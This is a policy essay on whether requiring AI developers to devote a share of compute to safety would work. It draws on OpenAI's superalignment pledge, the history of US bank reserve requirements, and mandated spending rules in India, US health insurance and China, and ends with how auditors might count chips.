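OpenAI did not promise regular reports to outsiders or name a penalty for falling short. Kahn reports that departing employees, who might have exposed the shortfall, had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Kwon told the senators that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

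OpenAI could have made a promise that outsiders could check. For example, it could have promised to give the alignment team control of 5,000 chips of a named type until July 2027, publish their use every quarter, and pay an outside nonprofit twice the value of any shortfall. If Murati did think 20 percent was unrealistic, OpenAI would probably have offered much less compute on those terms.

The promise, though loose, helped OpenAI retain staff for a while. Leike told the New Yorker that the creation of the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". But by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024). Providing the promised compute would not by itself have made up for the loss of these staff.

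Altman has defended changing his mind in general, though not about this pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who never changes course, in a field where "things change extremely quickly". That is a fair reason to let companies revise their promises, which they can do openly by stating in advance when a promise may change and publishing the new amount when it does.

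### Could OpenAI have kept the promise anyway?

OpenAI may well have met the pledge as Kwon worded it. In the illustration, the company had 1,300 unit-years of capacity in the first three years. If all its safety work used an average of 1.5 percent of that, the total would have reached 20 unit-years by July 2026, a year early. Anthropic's safety research used an estimated 4 percent of its total compute in 2026, and OpenAI also has a very large service to monitor. According to thezvi, a member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as roon says the team is one of the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes.

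The trouble with this defence is that OpenAI could have met such a pledge without changing anything. It was already testing models and monitoring for abuse before July 2023. In its 2024 safety update, it credited part of its safety progress to building smarter models, which make fewer factual errors. If building smarter models qualifies as safety work, some of the compute for an ordinary training run could count toward the 20 percent.

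If Altman's version refers to current capacity, OpenAI is much less likely to have met it. To meet it, OpenAI would need to devote about five times Anthropic's estimated share to safety, unless it counted a good deal of ordinary model development as safety work.

To show what became of the pledge, OpenAI would have to disclose how much compute it had secured on 5 July 2023 and how much each safety project has used since, adjusted for the type of chip. It would also need to publish its rule for what counts, along with figures for the year before the pledge so that outsiders could see how much of the work was new. Superintelligence alignment would need a separate total, though even specialists might disagree about what belongs in it. Roon says the present team does the same kind of work as the old one, such as looking for deceptive behaviour, while Zvi Mowshowitz regards most of it as improving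 current and near-future models.

Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some internal code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Their first assessments concern whether models are aligned and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. An assessor could find good safeguards without learning what share of the chips went to safety. To determine whether OpenAI had kept its pledge, an assessor would need the compute records from 2023 onward.

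## Did reserve requirements constrain banks?

Unlike OpenAI's pledge, bank reserve requirements had the force of law, and regulators measured them in dollars. American states began to impose them after a banking panic in 1837, and Congress added federal ones in the 1860s. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its requirements to zero only in March 2020.

Banks can hold the required fraction of their deposits as cash or as a balance at the central bank. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and a required reserve ratio of 10 percent. Its balance sheet might look like this.

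| What the bank owns | Amount | Where the money came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the central bank | 10 | Deposits | 100 |
| Government bonds | 20 | Shareholders (capital) | 10 |
| Loans | 80 | | |
| Total | 110 | Total | 110 |

The bank can lend or invest everything except the 10 at the central bank. If that balance earns no interest, the requirement works like a tax. Anderson (2002), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put the tax at $4 a year on a $1,000 deposit, given a 10 percent ratio and a market interest rate of 4 percent. That is the loss for a bank that would otherwise hold no reserves. Suppose instead that a bank would keep 6 percent anyway to pay out cash and settle cheques, which is its baseline in the sense used earlier for developers. It loses interest on only the other 4 percent, or $1.60 a year.

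People often confuse reserves with capital, which is on the other side of the balance sheet. If a regulator required this bank to have capital of 15 instead of 10, the bank would have to raise 5 more from shareholders and borrow 5 less, but it could still lend all of its capital. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, who argue for higher capital requirements, stress that these requirements limit borrowing and do not lock money away. Money and Banking's *Liquidity Regulation is Back* describes capital rules as restricting a bank's liabilities and liquidity rules as restricting its assets.

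A safety compute share resembles a reserve requirement because it restricts how a developer uses its resources without restricting how it raises money. But reserves sit idle, while safety compute is supposed to produce research. The closest match to bank reserves is compute that a developer holds back for emergencies, though unused chip time can't be saved for later the way money can.

### A reserve that banks were afraid to spend

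The early requirements were meant to ensure that banks could pay depositors who wanted their money back. *Lessons from the Historical Use of Reserve Requirements in the United States* (Carlson, 2013) cites an early critic named Kettell, who asked in 1848 what use gold was to a bank that could not legally part with it. The Secretary of the Treasury made much the same complaint about the federal rule in 1894.

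If depositors withdraw 5 from the bank in the balance sheet above, it has 5 in reserves against deposits of 95, but it needs 9.5. Each unit it pays out lowers its reserves by 1 but lowers the requirement by only 0.1, so a bank that holds exactly the minimum breaks the rule with the first withdrawal. A bank that starts with reserves of 15 can pay out about 5.6 before it reaches the minimum. A bank could sell bonds to get more cash, but in a panic many other banks are trying to do the same.

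Defenders of the rule replied that the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the federally chartered banks, could let them run down their reserves in a crisis. The Comptroller did have that discretion, but the law did not specify when banks could use the reserve, and according to the *Bankers' Magazine* in 1907, many bankers felt they could not use it.

Part of the reserve would have been hard to spend in any case, because it wasn't cash. Banks outside the major cities had to hold 15 percent of deposits in reserve, but three fifths of that could be a deposit at a bank in a larger city. That bank had to hold 25 percent of the deposit in reserve, half of which could be a deposit in New York. If every bank held only its minimum, a country bank's $15 reserve on $100 of deposits had about $7.40 in cash behind it across all three levels of banks. When country banks all asked for their money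 at once, the city banks ran short of cash.

Banks seem to have held on to their reserves in panics. Carlson compared banks that reported both in September 1892 and in October 1893, shortly after a severe panic. The median bank's total reserve ratio was slightly higher after the panic, and its cash had risen by more than 5 percentage points as it pulled money back from other banks. These figures would not show whether a bank had spent its reserve during the panic and rebuilt it by October. But in the panic of 1907, New York banks restricted payments while they still had reserves of about 21 percent of deposits, below the required 25 percent. Fear of the regulator may not explain all of this, since a bank that expects a run wants more cash whatever the law requires.

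In *Liquidity risk management*, Goodhart (2008) revived the objection for modern rules that make banks hold assets they can sell quickly. He tells of a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds a single taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local bylaw requires one taxi to stand ready at the station at all times.

Goodhart prefers that supervisors apply general principles with discretion. If there must be fixed ratios, he wants sanctions that get tougher as a bank falls further short. Without such sanctions, he expects supervisors to ignore shortfalls or banks to cut their lending sharply.

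The federal law of the 19th century had no such graduated penalties. The Comptroller could order a bank that fell short to stop making loans and paying dividends, and after 30 days he could move to put it into receivership. Carter Glass, a sponsor of the law that created the Federal Reserve, said in 1913 that these penalties were so severe that regulators had never used them, and that some banks had been short for years. A writer named Tucker had suggested a better design in 1839, a moderate penalty proportional to the shortfall.

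In ordinary times, many banks held far more reserves than required. In Carlson's sample of 208 banks in 1892, reserves averaged about 29 percent of deposits both for country banks, which needed 15 percent, and for banks in larger cities, which needed 25 percent. If the requirement had determined what a typical bank held, the city banks should have held much larger reserves relative to deposits than the country banks. The rule mattered more to banks near the minimum. A quarter of the city banks were below their 25 percent minimum, most of them by less than 3 percentage points, which suggests that they paid some attention to the rule but did not treat it as absolute.

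However, a bank that holds more than the minimum may still be responding to it. Opdyke, who wrote in favour of reserve requirements in 1858, expected a legal minimum of 20 percent to produce actual reserves of 25 to 30 percent, because no prudent bank would hold only the minimum. If he was right, raising the minimum would lead even banks with plenty of reserves to hold more. Economists have argued over a version of this claim for decades, because the Federal Reserve tested it in the 1930s.

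### The doubling of 1936 and 1937

By 1936 American banks had built up large reserves beyond what the law required. They had lived through the panics of 1930 to 1933, and gold was flowing in from abroad. Federal Reserve officials worried that banks might suddenly lend out these reserves and cause inflation. Using a power Congress had granted in 1935, the Federal Reserve doubled the required ratios in three steps, in August 1936, March 1937 and May 1937, and a serious recession followed.

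In their 1963 history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the doubling of reserve requirements. They argued that banks wanted the extra reserves as protection against another panic, so when the Federal Reserve made those reserves mandatory, banks cut lending to build up new ones. One bank can do this without losing deposits, but when all banks call in loans together, borrowers repay out of their deposits and the money supply shrinks.

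Federal Reserve officials had expected banks to accept a smaller cushion or to get the reserves from other safe assets. The table shows both responses for a hypothetical bank with deposits of 100, whose required reserve ratio rises from 10 to 20 percent.

| Assets | Before | After, if the bank accepts a smaller cushion | After, if the bank cuts loans to restore its cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reserves | 10 | 20 | 20 |
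| Reserves above the requirement | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Deposits at other banks | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Government bonds | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Loans | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock (2011) concluded in *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the Recession of 1937-1938?* that the requirements did not bind even after they doubled. They compared 26 groups of banks and found that reserves rose relative to deposits in some groups but fell or stayed level in others, although requirements increased for every group. They attributed the rises to changes in local conditions.

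Data on groups of banks can hide what individual banks do, so the same economists later collected individual banks' accounts. At the time, the Federal Reserve's requirements applied only to banks that belonged to its system. *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession?* (Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock, 2022) pairs member banks with non-members of similar size in the same town or state and compares their loan growth from 1935 to 1937. In one sample of 93 pairs, loans grew by 9.4 percent at member banks and 10.6 percent at non-members. In two other samples, loans grew slightly faster at member banks. None of these differences was statistically significant.

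With so few pairs, the comparison could miss a moderate effect. It also leaves out the twelve cities with Federal Reserve Banks, including New York, where banks increased their reserves most persistently. But separate work on New York state by Park and Van Horn, cited by Calomiris and colleagues, also found no cut in lending.

Country banks got their new reserves mostly by moving money they had kept at other banks, while New York City banks mainly reduced their holdings of government bonds. Federal Reserve staff had predicted this. In January 1937 they calculated that all but 61 member banks could meet the next increase just by moving deposits from other banks, and those 61 had bonds they could sell. The 61 were large banks, though, with about a fifth of all member banks' assets.

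Doubling reserve requirements slowed loan growth at member banks that had fewer spare reserves beforehand, but banks with ample reserves made up for it by lending more. Banks also managed the specific asset that counted toward the requirement more carefully. Traits that partly determined a bank's requirement, such as its location and mix of deposits, explained 17 percent of the variation in reserves between banks in 1935 and 51 percent by 1937. The rule changed which safe assets banks held, but probably had little effect on their total lending.

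Friedman and Schwartz's account still has some support. Banks' excess reserves fell from between 5 and 7 percent of deposits to between 2 and 3 percent, then rose again after 1937, as we would expect if banks wanted their cushion back. But part of that rise came from the Federal Reserve lowering the requirement in April 1938. The recession also has other plausible causes, including tax increases and a Treasury policy that stopped gold inflows from adding to bank reserves.

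### Moving deposits out of the count

A bank can also meet a reserve requirement by reducing the deposits on which the regulator calculates it. In the 1920s banks had to hold smaller reserves against savings deposits than against deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. Customers normally had to bring a passbook to the bank to withdraw savings. Some banks began keeping a duplicate passbook so that customers could write cheques on a savings account. In 1931 Federal Reserve staff concluded that they could not define the two categories "without opening the doors to evasions of the intent of the law", and they favoured one ratio for all deposits.

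In the 1990s banks used software to do what they had done with duplicate passbooks seventy years earlier. By then a large bank had to hold reserves of 10 percent against most of the money in its transaction accounts, which customers use for everyday payments, but none against personal savings accounts. In January 1994 the Federal Reserve allowed a bank to start using a program that moved money between the two. *Retail Sweep Programs and Bank Reserves, 1994–1999* (Anderson and Rasche, 2000) describes how it worked. The program created a hidden savings account for each customer and moved in whatever the customer was unlikely to need soon, with no visible change to the customer's accounts. When cheques arrived, it moved money back. Savings accounts allowed only six such transfers a month, so on the sixth the program returned the whole balance.

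Some early versions moved the money on Friday evening and returned it on Monday morning. Because the Federal Reserve averaged deposits over all seven days of the week, this cut a bank's required reserves by three sevenths.

Anderson and Rasche give the example of a bank with $200 million in transaction deposits, which has to hold $16.6 million in reserves. If the program reclassifies two thirds of the deposits, the requirement falls to $3.3 million, though customers can still spend the full $200 million. The bank already keeps $10 million of cash in its vaults for customers, about three times the new requirement, so it no longer needs its balance at the Federal Reserve to meet it. It cuts that balance from $7 million to the $2 million it needs for settling payments and invests the other $5 million.

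By December 1999 banks were sweeping an estimated $370 billion this way, nearly 40 percent of the deposits that customers could withdraw easily, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Retail Sweeps and Reserves* (2001). In a sample from late 1998, nearly 70 percent of banks with more than $10 billion in assets used sweep programs, compared with 8 percent of those with less than $1 billion. The software presumably cost about the same to set up at any bank but saved small banks much less.

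Anderson and Rasche estimate that sweeps reduced required reserves by $23.6 billion by the end of 1999, but that banks' actual reserves fell by only $15.3 billion. Actual reserves fell less because many banks stopped cutting them once they reached the amount they needed for daily business, about 6 percent of transaction deposits. Among the banks that swept deposits, the requirement stopped constraining 442 and continued to constrain 113. Anderson and Rasche conclude that the requirement had become a "voluntary constraint" for most banks.

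The Federal Reserve could have prevented sweeping, as it had blocked similar schemes before, including a bank's proposal to give each customer several savings accounts and rotate money among them to stay under the limit on transfers. In 1994 it chose to allow sweeping, and it did not require banks to report when they started or how much they moved. Anderson and Rasche had to infer the programs from banks' regular reports, looking for two-week periods when transaction deposits fell and savings rose by about the same amount.

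### Paying interest, then dropping the rule

Banks evaded the requirement because reserves earned nothing. Lawrence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor, told Congress in 2000 that banks would probably reduce or abandon sweeping if the Fed could pay interest on reserves. Anderson and Rasche doubted it, because a bank that swept its deposits could lend the freed reserves at a higher rate than the one Meyer had in mind.

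After the Federal Reserve began paying interest on reserves in 2008, the requirement's annual cost per dollar of deposits was the reserve ratio multiplied by the gap between what the bank could earn elsewhere and what the Fed paid. If a bank could earn 4 percent elsewhere and the Fed paid 3.9 percent, the annual cost on Anderson's $1,000 deposit would fall from $4 to 10 cents. A bank that could make sound loans at 7 percent would still forgo $3.10, so Anderson and Rasche's doubt was reasonable.

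During the same financial crisis, and again in 2020, the Federal Reserve bought huge quantities of bonds with newly created reserves, which left banks with far more reserves than the rules required. The Fed cut the required ratio to zero in March 2020, and Calomiris and colleagues report that it was still zero in August 2023. Banks still held very large reserves after the cut.

Regulators still use the idea behind the requirement. After the 2008 crisis, they introduced a liquidity coverage ratio, which makes large banks hold enough safe, easily sold assets to get through a month of heavy withdrawals. The Richmond Fed notes that it closely resembles the old reserve requirements, which failed to prevent panics. The new rule counts government bonds as well as reserves, so a bank gains less by swapping one for the other. Goodhart's question about whether a bank can use the assets in a crisis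 applies equally to the new rule.

### What carries over to compute

In both 1892 and 1937, many banks held more reserves than required, while others were at or near the minimum. A regulator setting a minimum for safety would therefore need to know how much each developer already devotes to it, not just the industry average. With only a handful of leading developers, a single percentage could easily require no change from the most careful company and a large increase from a rival.

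Opdyke's point about cushions may also apply to AI developers. A developer's safety share can vary from week to week, so a company facing a 5 percent floor might aim for 7 percent to avoid an accidental breach. It would need a smaller cushion if the regulator averaged its compute over a year. A long average also makes it harder to exploit the timing of the count, as banks did at weekends. If a regulator checked compute only in a known week each quarter, a developer could save its safety experiments for that week.

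The sweep programs suggest that a developer could evade a safety floor without making false claims about its safety work. Suppose the law requires at least 10 percent of research compute to go to safety, and a developer uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute that way. If it reclassifies 40 units of its other research as product development, the 6 units become 10 percent of the remaining 60, and it complies. A floor set as a share of all compute would prevent this, and Federal Reserve staff wanted one ratio for all deposits for the same reason. It would not stop the developer from stretching the definition of safety, a problem that also arises under other laws that fix a share of spending.

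A rule that made developers keep chips free for emergencies would run into Goodhart's taxi problem, because chips that must always stay free can't be used in an emergency. To be useful, the rule would have to state which incidents allow a developer to use the chips and how soon the developer must free them again. Its penalties should also start out mild enough that a regulator would impose them.

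Paying for the set-aside works less well for compute than for bank reserves. Interest on reserves gives a bank less reason to evade the requirement, and the bank cannot collect interest on reserves it does not have, because the central bank keeps the account. If a government paid developers for each hour of safety compute, they would have a new reason to describe capability research as safety research.

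Banks report deposits and reserves in standard categories, under close supervision. Anderson and Rasche used those reports to find the sweeps, which banks did not have to disclose. AI developers have no agreed accounts for compute. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can count the hours, but it can't necessarily tell what the developer used them for. Even good accounts would be less informative for compute than for bank reserves, because a dollar of reserves has the same value at every bank, while the value of an hour of safety compute depends on the experiment it runs.

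## What do firms do when a law fixes a share of their spending?

A safety floor would make a developer use compute for a particular purpose, unlike a bank reserve requirement, which makes a bank hold money back. Some governments already require or reward spending for particular purposes. India makes larger companies spend 2 percent of their profit on social causes. The United States makes health insurers spend most of their premiums on medical care, and China cuts taxes for companies that spend enough on research. The US agencies that mapped the human genome reserved a few percent of the project's budget for research on its ethical, legal and social effects.

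| Rule | Minimum | Consequence of spending less |
|---|---|---|
| India, social causes, from April 2014 | 2% of average profit over three years | At first, the company only had to explain; since 2021 it must hand over the shortfall |
| US health insurers, from 2011 | 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers, 85% from large employers | The insurer refunds the shortfall to customers |
| China, research, thresholds set in 2008 | 3%, 4% or 6% of revenue, depending on the company's size | The company pays 25% tax on profit instead of 15% |
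| US genome project, ethical and social research | 3% of the budget, later 5% | None; the agencies were dividing their own budgets |

### When spending rose

India's law covers any company with an annual profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 when the law passed) and any with large sales or net worth. Eligible causes include education, health, the environment and the arts. A company can't count spending that benefits its employees or spending it would have made in the normal course of business.

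Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied the accounts of nearly 4,000 listed companies from 2012 to 2015. They compared changes in social spending at companies the law covered with changes at companies too small to be covered. The law made a covered company about 33 percentage points more likely to report any social spending. Among companies with profits below 100 million rupees, the effect was only 5 points, although just 8 percent of the covered companies in that group had reported any social spending the year before.

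Some of this increase may only reflect better reporting. Most companies did not have to disclose their social spending until the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so a company that had been giving without disclosing it would look like a new donor. When they used only reported figures, spending still rose by an average of 9.7 million rupees per covered company.

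Companies spent more even though the law barely punished those that didn't. A company that spent less than the required 2 percent could comply by explaining why. One that neither spent the money nor explained faced a fine of less than $6,000 for a full year. Of 53 large companies, about a third spent at least 2 percent in the first year, and nearly all the rest gave explanations, which were often thin. Some said the requirement was new or that they had not found enough worthy causes in time.

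Investors seem to have expected the rule to cost companies money. When the plan became public in August 2010, the press described it as a strict requirement, with no option for companies to explain why they had not complied. Shares in companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3 percent relative to those just below it. A permanent loss of 2 percent of profit should reduce a company's value by about 2 percent, so investors apparently expected some administrative cost and almost no commercial benefit. The estimate is imprecise and just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

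### When the floor pulled high spenders down

India's 100 largest companies had to disclose their social spending a year before the law took effect, so Dharmapala and Khanna could see how much each had spent without the law. They found complete figures for 55 companies that made a profit in both years.

| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, before | Average share of profit, after | Total before (billion rupees) | Total after (billion rupees) |
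|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The companies below 2 percent added 8.5 billion rupees, but the companies above it cut 3.4 billion, which cancelled 40 percent of the increase.

The law is the most likely cause of the high spenders' cuts, though the evidence comes from only ten companies, and there were no large companies outside the law to compare them with. The high spenders might instead have had an unusually generous year before the law. But if companies were just drifting back toward the group's average of a little over 1 percent, those that started between 1 and 2 percent should also have cut their spending, and they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. Companies' shares were also widely scattered before the law, but afterwards many were at almost exactly 2 percent.

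Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies had been giving to earn a good reputation. A company that gives 4 percent stands out when others give nothing. Once everyone gives 2 percent, it may have to give 8 percent to stand out as much, and may decide this costs too much. Managers may also have taken the number in the law as the proper amount, or become less keen to give once giving was compulsory, but the data can't show which of these explanations is right.

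The fall may not have lasted. *India and Its Corporate Social Responsibility Mandate* (2019), a book chapter on the law's first five years, reports that a growing number of companies spent more than 2 percent.

In January 2021 India replaced "comply or explain" with penalties. A company that spends too little must now transfer the shortfall to a government-designated fund, or to a special bank account if the money is for an unfinished project. If it does neither, it faces a fine of twice the missing amount, up to 10 million rupees. This gives companies that spend less than 2 percent a stronger reason to reach that level, but not to exceed it. A company that spends more can count the excess toward its requirement over the next three years, so one that spends 3 percent this year can spend 1 percent next year.

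The American insurance rule does not seem to have led high spenders to cut back. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, found that the share of premiums spent on care rose mainly at insurers below the minimum. Insurers already above it could have raised premiums or paid for less care before the law, and the law gave them no new reason to do either. By contrast, Indian companies that gave generously had a new reason to cut back if their reputation depended on giving more than others.

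### When firms met the ratio by spending more

Congress hoped the insurance rule would lower premiums, but an insurer can also meet it by paying higher medical bills. If the minimum is 80 percent, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in bills could comply by cutting premiums to $90 or by letting bills rise to $80.

| Response | Premiums after any refund | Medical bills | Left for administration and profit |
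|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 | $72 | $28 |
| Lower premiums | $90 | $72 | $18 |
| Refund the shortfall | $92 | $72 | $20 |
| Pay higher bills | $100 | $80 | $20 |

This insurer keeps the same amount whether it pays higher bills or refunds customers. Higher bills may be more profitable, because the insurer can then spend less on negotiating prices with hospitals and checking claims. While its spending on bills is below the minimum, any dollar it saves on them goes back to customers as a refund, so it pays the full cost of bargaining and keeps none of the savings. Lowering premiums could still make sense if it attracted enough new customers.

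Cicala and colleagues used state-level accounts from 2005 to 2013 to test which response insurers chose. They compared insurers whose average ratio had been below the minimum in the five years before the rule with insurers that already met it. In the market for individual customers, the low-ratio insurers had been about 8 percentage points below the minimum, and their ratios rose by 7.3 points.

Most of that rise came from higher medical spending. Low-ratio insurers' medical spending per customer was 4.8 percent higher in 2011 than past trends and other insurers' experience would predict, and more than 11 percent higher by 2013. Their premiums were an estimated 3.6 percent lower than predicted in 2011 and less than 1 percent lower in 2013, but neither difference was statistically significant. On these estimates, medical spending accounts for more than nine tenths of the rise in the ratio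 by 2013. In the market for employers' plans, where insurers had been closer to compliance, medical spending rose by about 2 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Customers may still have benefited, because Cicala and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra spending came from more generous coverage and how much from higher prices for the same care. Other parts of the health reform took effect around the same time, including a rule that let people stay on their parents' insurance until 26. These might have changed who bought insurance, but new customers probably don't explain the result. Even if the low-ratio insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, those customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to produce it.

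The government agency that ran the programme claimed large savings. It took current medical bills and calculated how much higher premiums would have been at insurers' old ratios. If the insurer in the example raised its bills from $72 to $80 and kept its premium at $100, this method would give an old-ratio premium of $111 and count $11 as saved, even though the customer would still be paying $100. The agency assumed that bills would have risen anyway, but the rule itself may have caused the increase.

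Refunds fell from more than $1 billion for 2011 to about a third of that for 2013. The drop shows that more insurers were meeting the ratio, but by itself it doesn't show whether they did so in the way Congress intended.

### When firms relabelled costs

China's rule rewards companies for research spending, but the reward is large enough to act much like a penalty on those that fall short. Suppose a company has revenue of 300 million yuan, profit of 30 million and research spending of 8.7 million, or 2.9 percent of revenue. Reporting another 0.3 million as research would bring it to the 3 percent threshold for large companies. Its tax bill would then fall by about 3 million, provided it also passed a special audit and met other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

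Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many companies reported research spending at or just above the thresholds for the tax cut. They compared this cluster with the smoother pattern they would expect without the tax cut, and estimated that the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium ones and 10 percent at small ones.

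Evidence of the relabelling comes from companies' other administrative expenses. Chinese companies report research under administrative expenses, along with the general costs of running the business. If companies near the threshold had only been doing more research, their other administrative expenses should not have changed abruptly there. Those expenses dropped sharply, as they would if companies had moved ordinary office costs into the research category.

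Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which each company chooses between doing more research and relabelling other costs as research. They estimate that 24.2 percent of all reported research spending was relabelled. The relabelled share of the increase in spending could be much larger. For example, if a company's reported research spending rose from 60 to 100 and 24 of the 100 was relabelled, relabelling would account for 60 percent of the increase.

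How companies cheated depended on what outsiders could check. Chinese tax authorities keep invoices from both sides of a sale, so a company would have had trouble inventing a purchase but could much more easily relabel a real expense. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that companies relabelled other kinds of costs or shifted sales from one year to another.

American insurers had less room to relabel. They could count some spending on quality, such as programmes to prevent hospital readmissions, as medical care, but this came to only about 1 percent of premiums. Cicala and colleagues found that the permitted adjustments together raised the ratio only about 2 percentage points more at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds than at others. Most medical spending goes to doctors and hospitals, who keep their own records of what they received.

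The reward for relabelling was also much smaller in the United States. An insurer that relabelled a dollar of office costs as medical care avoided a dollar of refunds. The Chinese company in the example would save about ten yuan in tax for each yuan it relabelled, because relabelling a small amount takes it over a threshold that lowers the tax rate on its whole profit.

In India the problem was closer to substitution. The social spending was real, but Dharmapala and Khanna found that the law made covered companies less likely to advertise, which suggests that some paid for their social spending by cutting another way of buying goodwill.

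### When the money bought work without influence

The genome project's set-aside began at a press conference, when a reporter asked James Watson about the project's social effects and he promised on the spot to reserve money for studying them. Watson led the part of the project run by the National Institutes of Health, which reserved 3 percent of its genome budget at first and later 5 percent. Congress wrote the set-aside into law in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other agency involved, reserved 3 percent of its own genome budget.

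The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) estimated that the Human Genome Project would cost about $3 billion over 15 years, so 3 to 5 percent would be $90 million to $150 million. The National Institutes of Health programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics had spent almost $20 million by 1994. Dolan, Lee and Cho describe how the programme developed, and the study of these implications is now a research field.

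Relabelling was probably a minor problem for the genome project, which was new and had no existing ethics research to rename. A laboratory would also have had difficulty presenting DNA sequencing as a study of insurance discrimination. Most of the money therefore paid for work the project would not otherwise have funded.

Critics doubted that this work would affect decisions. Judith Swazey, a scholar of medical ethics, warned in 1992 that it would matter much less if scientists came to see it as politically necessary but irrelevant to the real work. People who had worked closely with Watson said he sincerely believed in it. But a grant to study the consequences of genetic testing gave its holder no authority over the laboratories making new tests possible.

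The ELSI Evaluation Committee, appointed in 1996 to review the programme, recommended in its *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* that a separate advisory committee in the office of the US health secretary develop policy on genetics. The evaluators evidently did not think research grants were enough. Dolan and colleagues also ask whether a set-aside within the genome institute's own budget can produce science policy in the public interest.

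However, Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the genome project's ethics programme was gaining influence with decision-makers. Its research could inform legislators even if it had little effect on the project that funded it.

### What an AI floor would share with these rules

Like the insurance rule, a compute floor would tie a required kind of spending to the total. Under a floor of 25 percent of all compute, each unit a developer adds to safety lets it use three more units for everything else. A developer that cares mainly about the other uses has little reason to make its safety compute productive. It could run an experiment on a larger model than necessary. If the rule counts chip-hours, it could also give the safety team its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with its alignment team when no rule applied.

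The comparison with insurers is imperfect because most safety researchers want results. If they find a way to run an experiment with half the compute, they will probably use the rest for another experiment. An insurance company has no department that benefits from a higher hospital bill. The risk of waste is greater when executives choose safety projects to meet the percentage than when researchers control the compute.

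AI developers that spend more than the law requires could also cut back, and with so few developers, this could matter more than in India. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute, one using 10 for safety and the other 2, and a government sets a floor of 5 percent. In India, the average company below the floor closed 58 percent of its gap, while the average company above it cut 71 percent of its excess. If the two developers did the same, the low spender would add about 1.7 units and the high spender would cut about 3.6, so total safety compute would fall from 12 units to about 10. Even if the government forced the low spender up to 5 percent, the total would still be slightly below 12.

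Whether the careful developer would cut back depends on why it spends more than the floor requires. A developer that wants to look safer than its rivals might cut back, as the Indian companies did. One that uses its safety research to make models customers can rely on would have less reason to cut back, since the floor doesn't make that research less useful. A government could forbid developers to fall below their own past share, but a developer that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep its share low until the rule took effect.

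Relabelling looks at least as easy for AI developers as it was for firms in China, because no outside supplier has a record of what an experiment was for. A government can reduce the reward for relabelling by charging developers in proportion to their shortfall, as the insurance rule does. If it instead banned a developer from releasing new models for being even a tenth of a percentage point short, it would recreate the Chinese threshold with far more money at stake.

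Chen and colleagues find that where relabelling is common, a threshold can produce more real research for the same public money than a tax credit open to everyone, because inspectors have fewer companies to audit. A floor on leading AI developers would have the same advantage, since only a handful of companies would need close inspection. But in their model, a lower threshold or a larger tax cut attracts companies with a stronger motive to relabel, so a modest floor would not necessarily be easier to police.

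The AI Futures Project's plan, which would let developers meet the floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits, is closest to the genome set-aside. A regulator could easily confirm that a nonprofit had received the chips, and the developer could not use them to train its next model. But the nonprofit might have no access to that model and no say over its release. A team inside the company has a better chance of changing how the company trains its models, but its work is much easier to confuse with ordinary product development. More compute alone does not give either group the power to delay a release.

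A government that wants to know whether a floor works should make developers report their safety compute for at least a year before it takes effect. Dharmapala and Khanna could compare what India's 100 largest companies spent before and after the law only because an earlier rule had made those companies disclose their spending. Without that rule, the cuts by the most generous companies might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has published only one week of data, which is too little for such a comparison.

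## Can an auditor tell safety compute from capability compute?

To enforce a floor on safety compute, an auditor has to know how much compute a developer has, how much of it serves outside customers, and how much of the rest goes to safety research instead of capability research. Chips are fairly easy to count, but it is so hard to determine what an experiment was for that the AI Futures Project, which suggested the 25 percent floor, would prefer a method that doesn't require auditors to do so.

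### Counting the chips

A developer that hides chips lowers its safety obligation. If it has 100 units of compute and conceals 20, a 25 percent floor requires 20 units of safety compute instead of 25, and the developer can use all the hidden chips for capability research.

Hiding that many chips would be difficult. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so an auditor can compare a developer's inventory with sales records, as well as with leases and electricity bills. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed following chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examined how companies that rent out chips could keep records of their customers and account for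 the compute each one uses.

A developer could still rent computing capacity in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as a way around some kinds of monitoring. To detect this, an auditor would need to examine the company's payments as well as its buildings.

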